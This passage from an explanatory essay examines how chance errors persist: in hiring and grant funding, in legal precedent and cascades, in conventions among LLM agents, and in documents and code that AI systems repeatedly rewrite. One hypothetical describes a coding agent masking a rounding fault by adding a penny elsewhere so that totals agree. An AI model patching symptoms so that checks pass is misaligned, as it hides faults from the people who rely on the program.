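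Watts told Yong that findings from such simple systems may not apply to careers or financial bubbles, and that nobody could ethically hand out career advantages at random. Two studies nevertheless come close to doing so, one because its author hired nearly a thousand people herself.

### First jobs and first grants

For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2013), Pallais ran an experiment on oDesk, an online freelance market. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and left the other 2,815 as a comparison group. She gave each person who did the work a public rating from one to five, based on measured speed, accuracy and punctuality.

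Among applicants who had never had a job on oDesk, 12% of the comparison group found work there in the next two months. Among those Pallais had hired and given a rating and a bland comment, 30% did, and their earnings from other employers averaged $27 instead of $10. A second group, not included in these figures, got more detailed comments. Applicants who already had oDesk experience gained nothing measurable from one more job with a bland comment, as we would expect from the urn, where one more ball makes little difference when there are already several.

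The timing suggests that the rating was the cause. Other employers could see at once that Pallais had hired someone, but they couldn't see the rating until nine to eleven days later. Her recruits were no more likely than the comparison group to find other work during that time, but they were more likely to find it in the week after the ratings appeared.

The experiment assigned jobs at random but the ratings were honest, so it measures the value of having a record at all, not the effect of a mistaken rating. The detailed comments give some indication of that effect. Among highly rated workers, those with bland comments earned $54 on average over the next two months, and a comment revealing a missed deadline lowered a similar worker's earnings by about $35. A false report of a missed deadline would presumably have lowered earnings by about as much, because employers couldn't check it. Workers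 could delete such comments without penalty, but only 4% of oDesk workers ever did.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed a different kind of first success for much longer. A Dutch programme ranks research proposals from people who have recently finished a doctorate, and gives €250,000 to everyone above a cutoff. The two applicants just above the line and the two just below have nearly the same scores, so which side they land on is close to chance. The sociologists compared what happened to them afterwards:

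| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Excluding the first grant, the funding gap was about €40,000 after four years and €180,000 after eight. With a constant yearly advantage, the gap would only have doubled. Some of the acceleration may come from the larger grants that researchers can apply for later in their careers.

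Winners' publications and citations didn't jump at the cutoff, so measurably better research doesn't explain their later success. Narrow losers did worse partly because they applied for mid-career grants less often. If they had applied as often as narrow winners and kept their own success rate of one in four, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. The rest of the difference comes from winners succeeding more often when they applied. Bol and colleagues think reviewers may have given winners credit for the earlier grant, though that grant may also have given them time to write better proposals.

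The effect isn't this large everywhere. In pooled data from 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants just above the funding cutoff won later funding, compared with 18% just below. The advantage came mainly from earlier winners applying again more often, and reviewers' scores didn't clearly favour them. A noisy rejection can therefore have lasting effects even if no later judge sees it, because the applicant may be less likely to apply again.

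### When the rater is an AI system

None of these studies involved an AI rater, so none measures how much AI noise changes a lasting reputation. Measuring that would require knowing how often the system reverses its judgement when run again, whether the judgement enters a record that other people use, and how much that record changes what happens next. The studies provide evidence only on the last of these, and only for markets in which people did the judging.

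Agreement between runs can look high and still leave many reversals. Suppose a system scores applicants and passes the top half, the scores follow a bell curve, and two runs on the same applicants have a correlation of ρ. The share of applicants who pass in one run and fail in the other is then

arccos(ρ) / π,

which is 14% when ρ = 0.9 and still 4.5% when ρ = 0.99. Most of the reversals happen near the cutoff. Someone whose typical score is exactly on the line gets different results from two runs half the time. For someone one standard deviation of the noise above the line, the figure is 27%, and at two standard deviations it is 4%.

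To find the real rate, a researcher has to give one system the same applicants twice. The résumé test by Kim and colleagues compared the ratings of 20 models, so it doesn't measure this rate. If the system is set to give identical answers to identical inputs, the researcher also has to vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a résumé or the order of the applicants. Otherwise the system will repeat its chance errors and appear free of noise.

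Suppose an AI system with ρ = 0.9 judged 1,000 grant applications and passed half of them. About 72 winners would have lost on a second run, and about 72 losers would have won. With the 16-point gap that Bol and colleagues found, the first group would win about 12 later grants that would otherwise have gone to the second. With the two-point gap from the 14 programmes, the number would be one or two. So even if we knew the AI system's noise exactly, our estimate of its lasting effect could be wrong by a factor of eight.

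Hiring, credit and peer review also differ in whether a judgement enters a lasting record. In hiring, usually only the firm and the applicant know about a rejection, but a job goes on the applicant's CV. A rejected applicant's record lacks that entry, as it did for Pallais's comparison group.

Credit works more like the case of the two designers. If a lender wrongly approves someone, missed payments soon expose the mistake, but if it wrongly refuses someone, that person builds no repayment history with it, so it never learns that they would have paid. Even if a scoring system's errors are as often generous as harsh, the lender will therefore correct only the generous ones. If the system then learns from the repayment records, it will have no data on the people it wrongly refused.

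An author can usually send a rejected paper to another journal, but this protects the author only to the extent that the next journal judges the paper independently. If a borderline paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each of three journals and they judge independently, all three will reject it 12.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI system and it returns the same verdict each time, all three will reject it 50% of the time.

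If one AI model gives the star ratings for all of a freelancer's jobs, the mistakes those ratings share don't average out, however many jobs there are. Showing the model the freelancer's existing score could make this worse if the model copied that score, as Gao and Xiao's agents copied top-rated reports.

When two people near a cutoff are about equally good, a funder that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing, but the mistake harms the person who was turned down. It also misleads later judges who take the difference in the two people's records for a difference in ability. Yong considers a stronger argument for not worrying about such errors, that feedback is useful because it magnifies small differences in merit. He answers that people rarely assess merit systematically, since nobody looks at every project on Kickstarter before donating.

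An online market could measure the link directly by combining the designs of Pallais and of Muchnik and colleagues. It would have an AI system score each newcomer's first job twice, publish one of the two scores at random, and follow everyone for six months. Only chance would determine whether a newcomer's higher or lower score was published, so any later gap in jobs or ratings between the two groups would be the lasting effect of the system's noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 20% to 25%, the market would need about 1,100 newcomers in each group whose two scores differed, which is fewer people in total than Pallais's experiment had.

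## Legal precedent and institutional rules

A court's ruling can become a precedent, which later judges take as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. A single precedent can decide the next case by itself, whereas an old star rating counts for less as new ratings are added. One mistaken ruling may therefore affect similar cases for decades.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models the growth of judge-made law with a dispute over a dog bite. A dog off its lead has bitten someone, and a court must decide whether the owner should pay. The right rule depends on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place was, each measured from 0 to 1, and makes the owner pay if the two add up to at least 1. The owner of a gentle dog should pay if it bites someone in a playground, but the owner of a fierce dog shouldn't if the bite happens in an empty forest. The first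 case, however, concerns only the dog's aggressiveness, so the first judge can only set a threshold, A, above which owners pay.

If every combination of the two facts is equally common, the share of cases that this rule gets wrong is

A²/2 + (1−A)²/2 = 0.25 + (A − 0.5)².

If wrongly favouring the owner is as bad as wrongly favouring the victim, the best threshold is 0.5, which still gets 25% of cases wrong because it ignores the crowd. If the judge mistakenly chooses 0.8, 34% of cases go wrong, mostly by denying payment to victims who should have received it. A threshold of 0.2 would harm owners just as much. If half of judges chose 0.8 and the other half chose 0.2, the average threshold would be 0.5, but every court would get 34% of its cases wrong.

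A later judge who follows the 0.8 ruling repeats the mistake in full. A judge who extends it, perhaps by applying the same threshold to horses, carries the mistake into cases the first judge never considered.

A judge can also distinguish the new case, which means accepting the old ruling but holding that a further fact matters, here the crowd. The judge sets one crowd threshold for dogs below 0.8 and another for fiercer ones, and the best thresholds (0.6 and 0.1) reduce the share of wrong results to 17%. If the first judge had chosen 0.5, the best thresholds would have reduced it to 12.5%. The first mistake therefore still adds 4.5 percentage points to the share of wrong results, half of the original nine.

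A judge with enough authority can overrule the precedent and set a new threshold. This replaces the old mistake with the new judge's own.

### Precedent as capital

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treat the precedents in a field of law as a capital stock, much like a firm's machines. The stock supplies information about what courts will punish and how severely. Judges add to it by deciding new cases, and it loses value as circumstances change. A ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons, for instance, is worth less once people drive cars. If L is the stock, I the new precedents and δ (delta) the share of value lost each year, then

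L(t) = I(t−1) + (1−δ) · L(t−1).

This is the retention formula with a = 1 − δ. To estimate δ, Landes and Posner recorded the age of every case cited in 658 US federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975, and in 156 Supreme Court decisions from the 1974 term. They then compared the number of citations to cases from each past period with the number of opinions written in that period. If judges paid no attention to a precedent's age, the ratio of citations to opinions would be the same for old and new cases.

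The ratio fell with age, by 2% to 7% a year in most fields. For appeals courts citing one another across all fields, the rate was about 4%, a half-life of about 16 years. The rate for civil rights was an extreme 33%, but that estimate came from only 43 decisions in a field that was changing fast.

If mistakes faded at the same rates as citations, the law would be fairly safe from accumulated noise. The spread of accumulated errors would level off at about five times the noise that one year's rulings add if 2% faded each year, and at under three times if 7% did.

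Some mistakes would fade more slowly than others. Landes and Posner expected broad rulings to last longer than narrow ones, just as a general-purpose machine stays useful longer than one built for a single task. They assumed that Supreme Court rulings were broader than other courts' rulings, and in the appeals court sample, Supreme Court rulings lost citations more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons. If breadth is the reason, mistakes that affect more cases would also last longer.

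*Legal Precedent* also explains how the stock of precedents replenishes itself. People usually go to court instead of settling because they disagree about who would win. Outdated precedents make such disagreements more common, so more cases reach court and judges write new precedents. But a precedent that is clear but wrong will probably be hard to correct, like the designer's unlucky first rating. Both sides can predict the result, so they settle, and no judge gets a chance to reconsider the rule.

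Rubin and Priest suggested in 1977, according to Gennaioli and Shleifer, that people are more likely to go to court over an inefficient rule than to settle, so courts replace bad rules sooner than good ones. Hadfield replied in 1992 that less efficient precedents don't necessarily face more challenges. The answer probably depends on who bears the loss. A railway that loses money under a bad rule in hundreds of cases a year has reason to keep challenging it, while someone bitten by a dog once in a lifetime doesn't.

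### Why fewer citations may not mean less influence

Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, found a faster decline. The Supreme Court's citations to a precedent fell by about 81% between the precedent's first and twentieth years, equivalent to a steady loss of about 8% a year.

Most of the loss comes early, however, and what remains declines slowly. The political scientist Lee Epstein, reviewing the study for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, reports that it covered all 6,299 decisions the Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms. The predicted chance of a citation fell by 25% within five years of a decision, but by only 4% between the fifteenth and twentieth years. This may help explain why Landes and Posner, whose data reached back a century, found a lower rate. It also means that a single retention figure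 describes precedent badly.

Black and Spriggs also tested many possible reasons why some precedents fade faster than others. Political distance between the Court that issued a ruling and the Court now sitting made almost no difference. Precedents faded more slowly if the Court had interpreted them often or if they were central to its network of citations, but these advantages mostly disappeared after about a decade.

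These figures measure how often judges mention a ruling, which can differ from how much it affects their decisions. Suppose ten courts apply the 0.8 threshold for dog bites one after another, and each cites only the most recent ruling. The original decision gets one citation, from the first of the ten, but its threshold decides all ten cases. A researcher counting citations would wrongly conclude that the mistake had faded.

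Landes and Posner describe an even more extreme case, the superprecedent. This is a ruling that settles a question so clearly that nobody litigates the question again, so no court ever cites the ruling. They think superprecedents are rare because a very specific ruling covers too few cases to matter much, and a very general one leaves too much room for argument to prevent lawsuits.

A high citation count can also mislead. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* notes that some citations are incidental and others are negative, so judges may cite a ruling often because they keep rejecting it. To measure how long a mistake lasts, a researcher would have to read later cases and check whether they would have come out differently without the mistake.

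### How courts can agree on the wrong answer

Courts that don't have to follow one another may still do so, because another court's decision is evidence about the right answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that such reasoning can lead to an informational cascade, in which it is rational for each person to copy those who went before, whatever their own information suggests.

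Their simplest model, put in terms of courts, has a series of courts answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a statute is valid. Yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each court studies the question and forms a private view, which is right with probability p. It knows how the earlier courts decided, but not what their private views were. If the evidence for each answer is equally strong, it tosses a coin.

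Suppose that p is 0.6 and the right answer is yes. The first court simply follows its own view. If the second court's view agrees with the first decision, it decides the same way, and otherwise it tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

both decide yes: p(1+p)/2 = 0.48

both decide no: (1−p)(2−p)/2 = 0.28

one decides each way: p(1−p) = 0.24

If the first two courts both decide yes, the third will decide yes even if its own view is no. Its view cancels the first court's, but the second court's decision is still evidence for yes, because a yes more often comes from a view of yes than from a coin toss. The third court would put the chance that yes is right at about 53%, just enough for it to decide yes. Since it would have decided yes whatever its view, later courts learn nothing from its decision. The fourth court therefore has the same evidence as the third had, and it copies too,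 as does every court after it.

If the first two courts disagree, their decisions cancel and the third court starts afresh. Sooner or later two courts in such a pair agree, so the chance that the whole series settles on the wrong answer is

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48) = 37%.

This takes little time. After ten courts, the chance that no cascade has started is below 0.1%.

| Accuracy of each court's private view | One court deciding alone is wrong | Cascade settles on the wrong answer | Majority vote of 11 independent courts is wrong |
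|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

A long line of courts that watch one another is barely more accurate than a single court. The last column shows that the courts' private views contain enough information to do much better, but most of it goes unused because the courts stop acting on their own views.

In this model, a wrong yes is as likely as a wrong no, so the errors would balance over many separate legal questions. But each question would still have a 37% chance of a wrong answer that no later court corrects. The order of the courts' views also matters. If the first two courts privately think no and the next hundred think yes, all of them decide no. Early draws have a similar influence in the Pólya urn, although later draws there still have some effect.

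A cascade is easier to break than it looks. When p is 0.6, the two decisions that start it make the favoured answer only 63% likely to be right. That figure stays the same however many courts follow, because their decisions add no information. A new court whose private view is right 65% of the time would therefore trust its own view over the precedent. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress this fragility and use it to explain why fashions and social attitudes can change suddenly. But the new court has to realise that the later decisions added no evidence. It can do so in the model because everyone there knows how everyone else reasons.

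In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) apply similar reasoning to appeals courts. In their model, each court has some private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law and can also see what other appeals courts have decided. Later courts rely more and more on those decisions and less on their own information. Daughety and Reinganum illustrate this with a provision that six regional federal appeals courts in the United States had found constitutional before the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional.

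If six courts with 60% accuracy decided independently and all agreed, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. If they followed the cascade model, they would be wrong 37% of the time. The weight that six matching decisions deserve therefore depends on whether the later courts reasoned independently. This one example can't show whether they did, because six careful courts may also agree when a law looks valid under every earlier precedent and the Supreme Court then changes direction.

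Daughety and Reinganum add that a supreme court seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree, so a mistake they all share may never reach it. Disagreement between circuits makes review more likely, so review catches errors that differ between courts more easily than errors they share.

Real courts have a major advantage over those in the cascade model because they publish their reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see their predecessors' private information as well as their decisions. In that version, someone who follows the majority still reveals their own evidence, so a long enough run of contrary evidence changes the result. A judge who writes "we have doubts, but five circuits disagree with us" gives later courts similar information, which they wouldn't have if the opinion only listed the five circuits.

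### Whether later judges wash errors out

The judge Benjamin Cardozo was more optimistic. "The eccentricities of judges balance one another", he wrote in 1921, and he thought the law that emerged was better than any one judge's contribution. Gennaioli and Shleifer's main result, which they call the Cardozo theorem, is that the law improves on average as it evolves, even when judges pursue personal agendas.

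They use the dog bite example and make three assumptions. Judges favour owners or victims to different degrees, changing the law takes effort, and judges change it by distinguishing, which means bringing in a fact that the law had ignored. Because change takes effort, only judges who disagree strongly with a rule will alter it. When they do, the added fact makes the law more precise, whatever their motives.

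Suppose the first judge mistakenly set the aggressiveness threshold at 0.8. The second judge also favours owners, and sets both crowd thresholds 0.2 too high. The law now gets 24% of cases wrong, which is worse than the 17% a fair judge would have achieved but better than the 34% before, and slightly better than the best rule that ignores the crowd. The law improved even though both judges had the same bias, because the second one added a relevant fact.

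More extreme judges can do more damage. A second judge who wanted owners never to pay could set both crowd thresholds at 1, and half of all cases would then be decided wrongly. The result still holds because Gennaioli and Shleifer take the average before anyone knows which judges will hear the cases. A judge this extreme is as likely to come first as second, and a first judge who never made owners pay would already have decided half of all cases wrongly.

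The theorem describes the average over possible histories, but a country gets only one. In the model, the law is fixed for good once the second judge has acted, because no relevant facts are left to add. If that judge was the zealot, it doesn't help the victims that a different judge would have leaned the other way. The theorem gives a good reason to prefer a legal system in which judges can distinguish earlier cases, but it doesn't guarantee that later decisions will correct the early mistakes in any particular rule.

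The cascade model and the Cardozo theorem differ mainly on whether the next judge adds information. In a cascade, all the judges want the same right answer, so they defer to one another and don't use their own evidence. In the dog-bite model, judges want different things, so some of them refuse to defer and bring in new facts to argue for a different result. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that more polarised judges can therefore produce better law. Cascades are more likely where the question is a plain yes or no and the same facts arise every time, as with the validity of a statute. Errors are more likely to cancel out where new cases keep raising new facts, as in disputes over accidents and contracts.

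Cardozo's balance also requires eccentricities that differ from judge to judge. If every judge drafted with the same AI model, the model's leanings would appear in both the first ruling and the ruling that distinguished it. Using several models might not help much, because Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from three companies were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Judges using a shared model might still learn of a fact that everyone had missed, but they would tend to learn of the same facts and miss the same others.

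### The case for leaving a mistake alone

Overruling can remove a mistake that distinguishing would leave partly in place. But when Gennaioli and Shleifer modelled it in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, they found that it leads to unstable rules that rarely converge on efficient ones. To see why in the dog-bite example, suppose each judge who overrules sets a new threshold that is 0.3 too high or too low, at random. Mistakes don't accumulate, because each overruling removes the old one, but it also removes anything earlier judges had learned. The law always gets 34% of cases wrong, and people have to keep adjusting to new rules.

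In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court gave the best-known defence of leaving errors in place, in a dissent in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* He argued that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it correctly, even when the error is serious, provided that legislators can correct it. He made an exception for constitutional cases, where legislators can do very little.

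Some rules have hardly any error to correct. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all use the same one, so a country that picked its side by chance has lost nothing. Other rules are worth correcting if the benefit is greater than the harm to people who relied on them. Suppose courts hear 1,000 dog-bite cases a year. Replacing a threshold of 0.8 with one of 0.5 would prevent 90 wrong results in the first year. If the old rule would have lost 4% of its force each year anyway, the correction would prevent about 90/0.04, or 2,250, wrong results in total. A judge could weigh that against the harm to owners who had bought insurance, or decided not to, under the old rule.

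The calculation assumes that the judge knows the right threshold. If the new judge is as likely to be off by 0.3 as the old one was, the expected benefit is zero, and Brandeis's argument is clearly stronger.

Research suggests that decisions shaped by chance can last a long time. US federal appeals courts generally assign judges to cases at random, so the leanings of the judges who hear a case are partly a matter of chance. Daniel Chen and Susan Yeh used this random assignment to study eminent domain, the government's power to take private property in return for compensation. It let them estimate how the resulting precedents affected local economies, separately from the local conditions that led to the lawsuits.

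Zach Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly won a vote with policies that narrowly lost, much as Bol and colleagues compared grant applicants on either side of a cutoff. The winners were much more likely to be in force decades later. A margin of a few votes is close to noise, yet most of the losing policies evidently didn't take effect later. Either outcome of a nearly tied vote may be reasonable, though, so a lasting result isn't necessarily a mistake.

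### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can also create lasting rules among themselves, without a court or a vote. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

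All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either one of three Llama models from Meta or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups running on every model agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Groups as large as 200 agents also reached agreement.

Once a group had agreed, it kept its letter for as long as the researchers watched, with one exception described below. The agents soon forgot how the convention began, because their memories held only recent games, in which everybody used the same letter. So a group can have a retention near 1 even though every member forgets quickly. A line of rulings that each cite only the previous one works the same way.

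Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. If chance alone had decided the winner, each letter would have won equally often. The obvious explanation is that the agents preferred those letters from the start, and in some tests they did. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A.

In other tests, though, the agents had no measurable preference at first. Ashery and colleagues gave agents running on Llama 3.1 a choice between Q and M. An agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials when its memory was empty, and 48.7% of the time in its second game, both within the range of chance. In its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time, a clear preference, and groups then settled on M far more often than on Q.

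The preference came from how agents reacted to their past interactions. An agent that had failed twice, first by playing M when its partner played Q and then by playing Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no memory can't show this difference, so testing single decisions wouldn't reveal it.

So a group can lock onto one of several equally good letters, and it can also favour the same letter in run after run, even if each agent looks unbiased when tested alone. A developer who tests agents one at a time to check that errors average zero could therefore miss a bias in the group.

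How hard a convention was to change depended on the model and the letter. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%. In groups running on Llama 3.1, the weaker convention collapsed without any such agents.

No letter was the right answer, so the groups made no mistakes, and the models earned points only for agreeing. The game therefore resembles choosing which side of the road to drive on more than deciding a dog-bite case. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may react differently to their own history.

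### Errors in orders and errors in rules

The best-known AI errors in courts are invented cases. A language model can cite a case that never happened, complete with plausible parties and a date. Lawyers have put such citations in their filings, and in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) they got into a judge's order. A Georgia trial court relied on two nonexistent cases when it refused to reopen a divorce case, and the wife pointed this out on appeal. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that the husband's lawyer had used AI. It cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

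The mistake affected one couple, and an appeal removed it. Even if nobody had noticed, it probably wouldn't have spread far, because few trial decisions become precedents. Landes and Posner left trial decisions out of their study for that reason. The mistake would have been more serious if the appeals court had repeated the invented cases in a published opinion, because lower courts in the state would then have had a real precedent to follow.

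One successful appeal doesn't show how often such errors escape notice. The wife had a reason to check the order and the means to challenge it, which many people who lose in court don't have. An invented case is also unusually easy to catch, since anyone can look it up and find nothing. If an AI system misreads a real case, or describes a narrow ruling as a broad one, someone has to read the case to catch the error.

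The number of wrong results varies more when an AI system drafts a rule than when it drafts separate orders, even if it is equally reliable at both. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. If the system drafts 1,000 separate orders and its mistakes are independent, about ten orders will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about three. If it instead drafts one rule that decides 1,000 cases, the expected number of wrong results is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are wrong and a 1% chance that all of them are, so the standard deviation is about 100. The spread is the same as if copies of a model had each decided one case and their errors had a correlation of 1.

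The same applies when a government agency uses AI to draft regulations. A wrong number in a permit regulation affects everyone who applies, whereas one in a refusal letter affects only the person refused. Later drafts may then copy the regulation's number, and businesses may plan around it, until changing it would do more harm than leaving it in place. Unless the regulation has a sunset clause, it stays in force until someone amends or removes it.

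Rules have some protection against mistakes that individual orders lack. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, and a mistake that would affect a thousand firms gives each of them a reason to read the draft. Correcting a rule also corrects every later case, whereas ten bad orders need ten separate appeals. The comment process works least well when a mistake favours the people most likely to comment, or when each person it harms loses too little to complain.

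## Documents, code and training data that AI systems rewrite

When an AI system edits a file, it works on the latest version, including any errors from earlier edits. Suppose the shop owner asks it to sort the accounts by supplier, and it changes a £400 invoice to £4,000. Every later edit starts from the £4,000 figure, and nothing in the file marks it as a mistake. So a file that a model keeps rewriting is a stock, and its errors have a retention close to 1 unless someone compares the file with an older copy.

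### Twenty edits to one file

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test of how much of a document survives rewriting by AI. It uses real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking thousands of edited documents would normally take experts in every field, so the test pairs each edit with its reversal. For example, one instruction splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, and the next merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is an error.

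Each run chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and the model did every edit in a new session with no record of the earlier ones. A program written for each field then compared the result with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

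All 19 models that Laban and colleagues tested lost content. These are the average scores for five of them, with a last column that assumes every round trip costs the same percentage as the first:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at the first trip's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
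| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. A buyer who compared them on a single edit would have learned very little about which one to trust with a month of editing on the same file.

### Whether the damage compounds

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points on the first round trip. If compounding means that each trip destroys the same percentage of what is left, the model should have finished at about 72 (100 × 0.968¹⁰). It finished at 80.9 because the damage kept accumulating but slowed down. It lost an average of 1.8 points per trip over the next nine, with no loss on the last of them.

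Part of the reason is that most documents came with fewer than ten different tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten round trips of a single repeated task and 66.9 after ten with mixed tasks. A model that has already dropped the notes from a ledger can't drop them again. Laban and colleagues therefore expect larger losses if every task were new, as tasks often are at work.

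Averaging over many files also makes the losses appear to slow down. Suppose half the files lose 6.4% on every trip and the other half lose nothing. The average after one trip is 96.8, the same as Gemini's. After ten trips it is about 76, compared with 72 if every file lost 3.2% per trip, even though no file's rate of loss has changed.

The researchers extended the runs to 100 edits for four models, and none levelled off. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 edits and another 14 in the next 80, which left it at 58.7.

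Scores fell more for longer documents. Each extra 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. The paper says this effect snowballs, but it grew more slowly than the number of edits. At a constant rate, the loss would have reached 7 points after 20 edits. The loss from irrelevant documents in the model's input did grow faster than the number of edits, from 0.4 points to 6.3, but 0.4 points is too small a difference to give a reliable growth rate.

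The damage is also uneven across runs. Laban and colleagues call a loss of ten points or more in a single round trip a critical failure, and these failures caused over 80% of the loss in every model. Gemini had at least one in 38% of its runs. Its critical failures caused an average loss of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points in the runs that had any. Most files therefore come back from Gemini in fairly good condition and some are ruined, so a given file is unlikely to be close to the average of 81% intact. The vending businesses showed a similar pattern, with one breakdown separating the good runs from the bad.

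### Distance without direction

DELEGATE-52 can't show whether the models' errors average zero, because a similarity score measures how far a file is from the original but not in which direction. If a ledger entry should be £500, then £400 and £600 are equally wrong. A model whose errors are equally likely to be too high or too low could therefore get the same score as one whose errors are all too high, even though the second model would typically leave the ledger's total much further from the correct figure.

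A score also can't rise above 100, so every error lowers it or leaves it unchanged, as a failed test does in software repair. The score falls as errors accumulate, even if the errors in the underlying figures average zero.

A researcher could answer the question for money by adding up the ledger amounts after each round trip and recording whether the total was too high or too low. The question makes little sense for most content, such as melodies, where a second wrong note can't correct the first.

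Deletions don't average zero. Once a model drops an invoice from a file, a later edit can restore the details only by a lucky guess. An invented invoice for the same amount would correct the total, but the accounts would still be missing a real invoice and contain a false one.

Laban and colleagues estimated how much of the loss came from deletion by counting items, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after. Missing items accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, the figure was only 22–27%, and the rest came from items that were present but wrong. This method undercounts deletions, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged. Wrong entries may be worse for the owner than missing ones, because the owner could notice that a file had shrunk but would have to read every line to find an altered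 figure.

The test relies on errors rarely cancelling, since it would miss a mistake that the reverse edit happened to undo. The researchers argue that a model is very unlikely to make exactly the opposite mistake by chance. Their figures allow a rough check. Gemini's losses over a run added up to 22.2 points on average, but its final score was only 19.1 points below 100, so it regained about 3 points, or one-seventh of what it had lost. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 regained a similar share. Some of this apparent recovery may be imprecision in the scoring, and the check can't detect errors that cancelled within one round trip.

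### Copying, restructuring and code

How much content a file loses depends on what the model has to do to it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) had AI agents pass a message along a chain and measured recall, the share of the content still present in the last version. With strong models, recall was at least 97.3% after six steps in every message format. The paper concludes that serious loss requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content.

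Similarly, DELEGATE-52 found that GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, than on edits to particular strings of text. Its average score for one round trip was 94.0 on tasks with one kind of operation and 82.6 on tasks with five. So an assistant should do little harm if it only forwards the shop's accounts, but could do a lot if it reorganises them every week.

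The researchers also tested four models in a basic set-up that let them read and write files and run code. All four did worse than without these tools, although GPT 5.4 lost only another three points. The researchers' *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, posted by Microsoft in May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce such losses with checking steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the notes give no scores for those systems.

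Newer models probably do better too. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4. Laban and colleagues date the two versions 16 months apart. No one seems to have published scores for models released after the paper.

Python was the only field in which most models returned documents essentially intact after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 did so, and Microsoft puts the average loss for Python below 1%. Laban and colleagues connect this result to earlier findings that models do best where a program can check their work, since developers can then train them on the results.

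This is good news for anyone who asks a model to reorganise a program, but it may not apply to maintenance, where the code is supposed to change. DELEGATE-52 scores a model on whether it returns the code to its original state, so a model could pass every round trip and still make poor additions.

Tests protect code by removing the faults they cover, a protection most documents lack. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to the shop's ordering program, each change has a 10% chance of adding a fault, and the tests catch 90% of faults. The agent adds about 100 faults, and about ten remain after testing. Those ten have a retention of 1, and nothing offsets them because a program can't have a negative number of faults.

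Later changes can also make an old fault harder to remove. If a program rounds every price down by mistake, an agent may add a penny elsewhere to make the totals agree. Correcting the rounding would then make the totals wrong, just as correcting a number in a regulation can hurt the businesses that planned around it. To measure this, a researcher could have agents make the same long series of changes to several copies of one program and count the faults with tests the agents never see.

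### Models trained on model output

Training data can carry errors from one AI model to the next, because developers gather text from the web, including text that models wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues analysed an extreme case, in which each model learns only from the previous model's output. They called the result model collapse.

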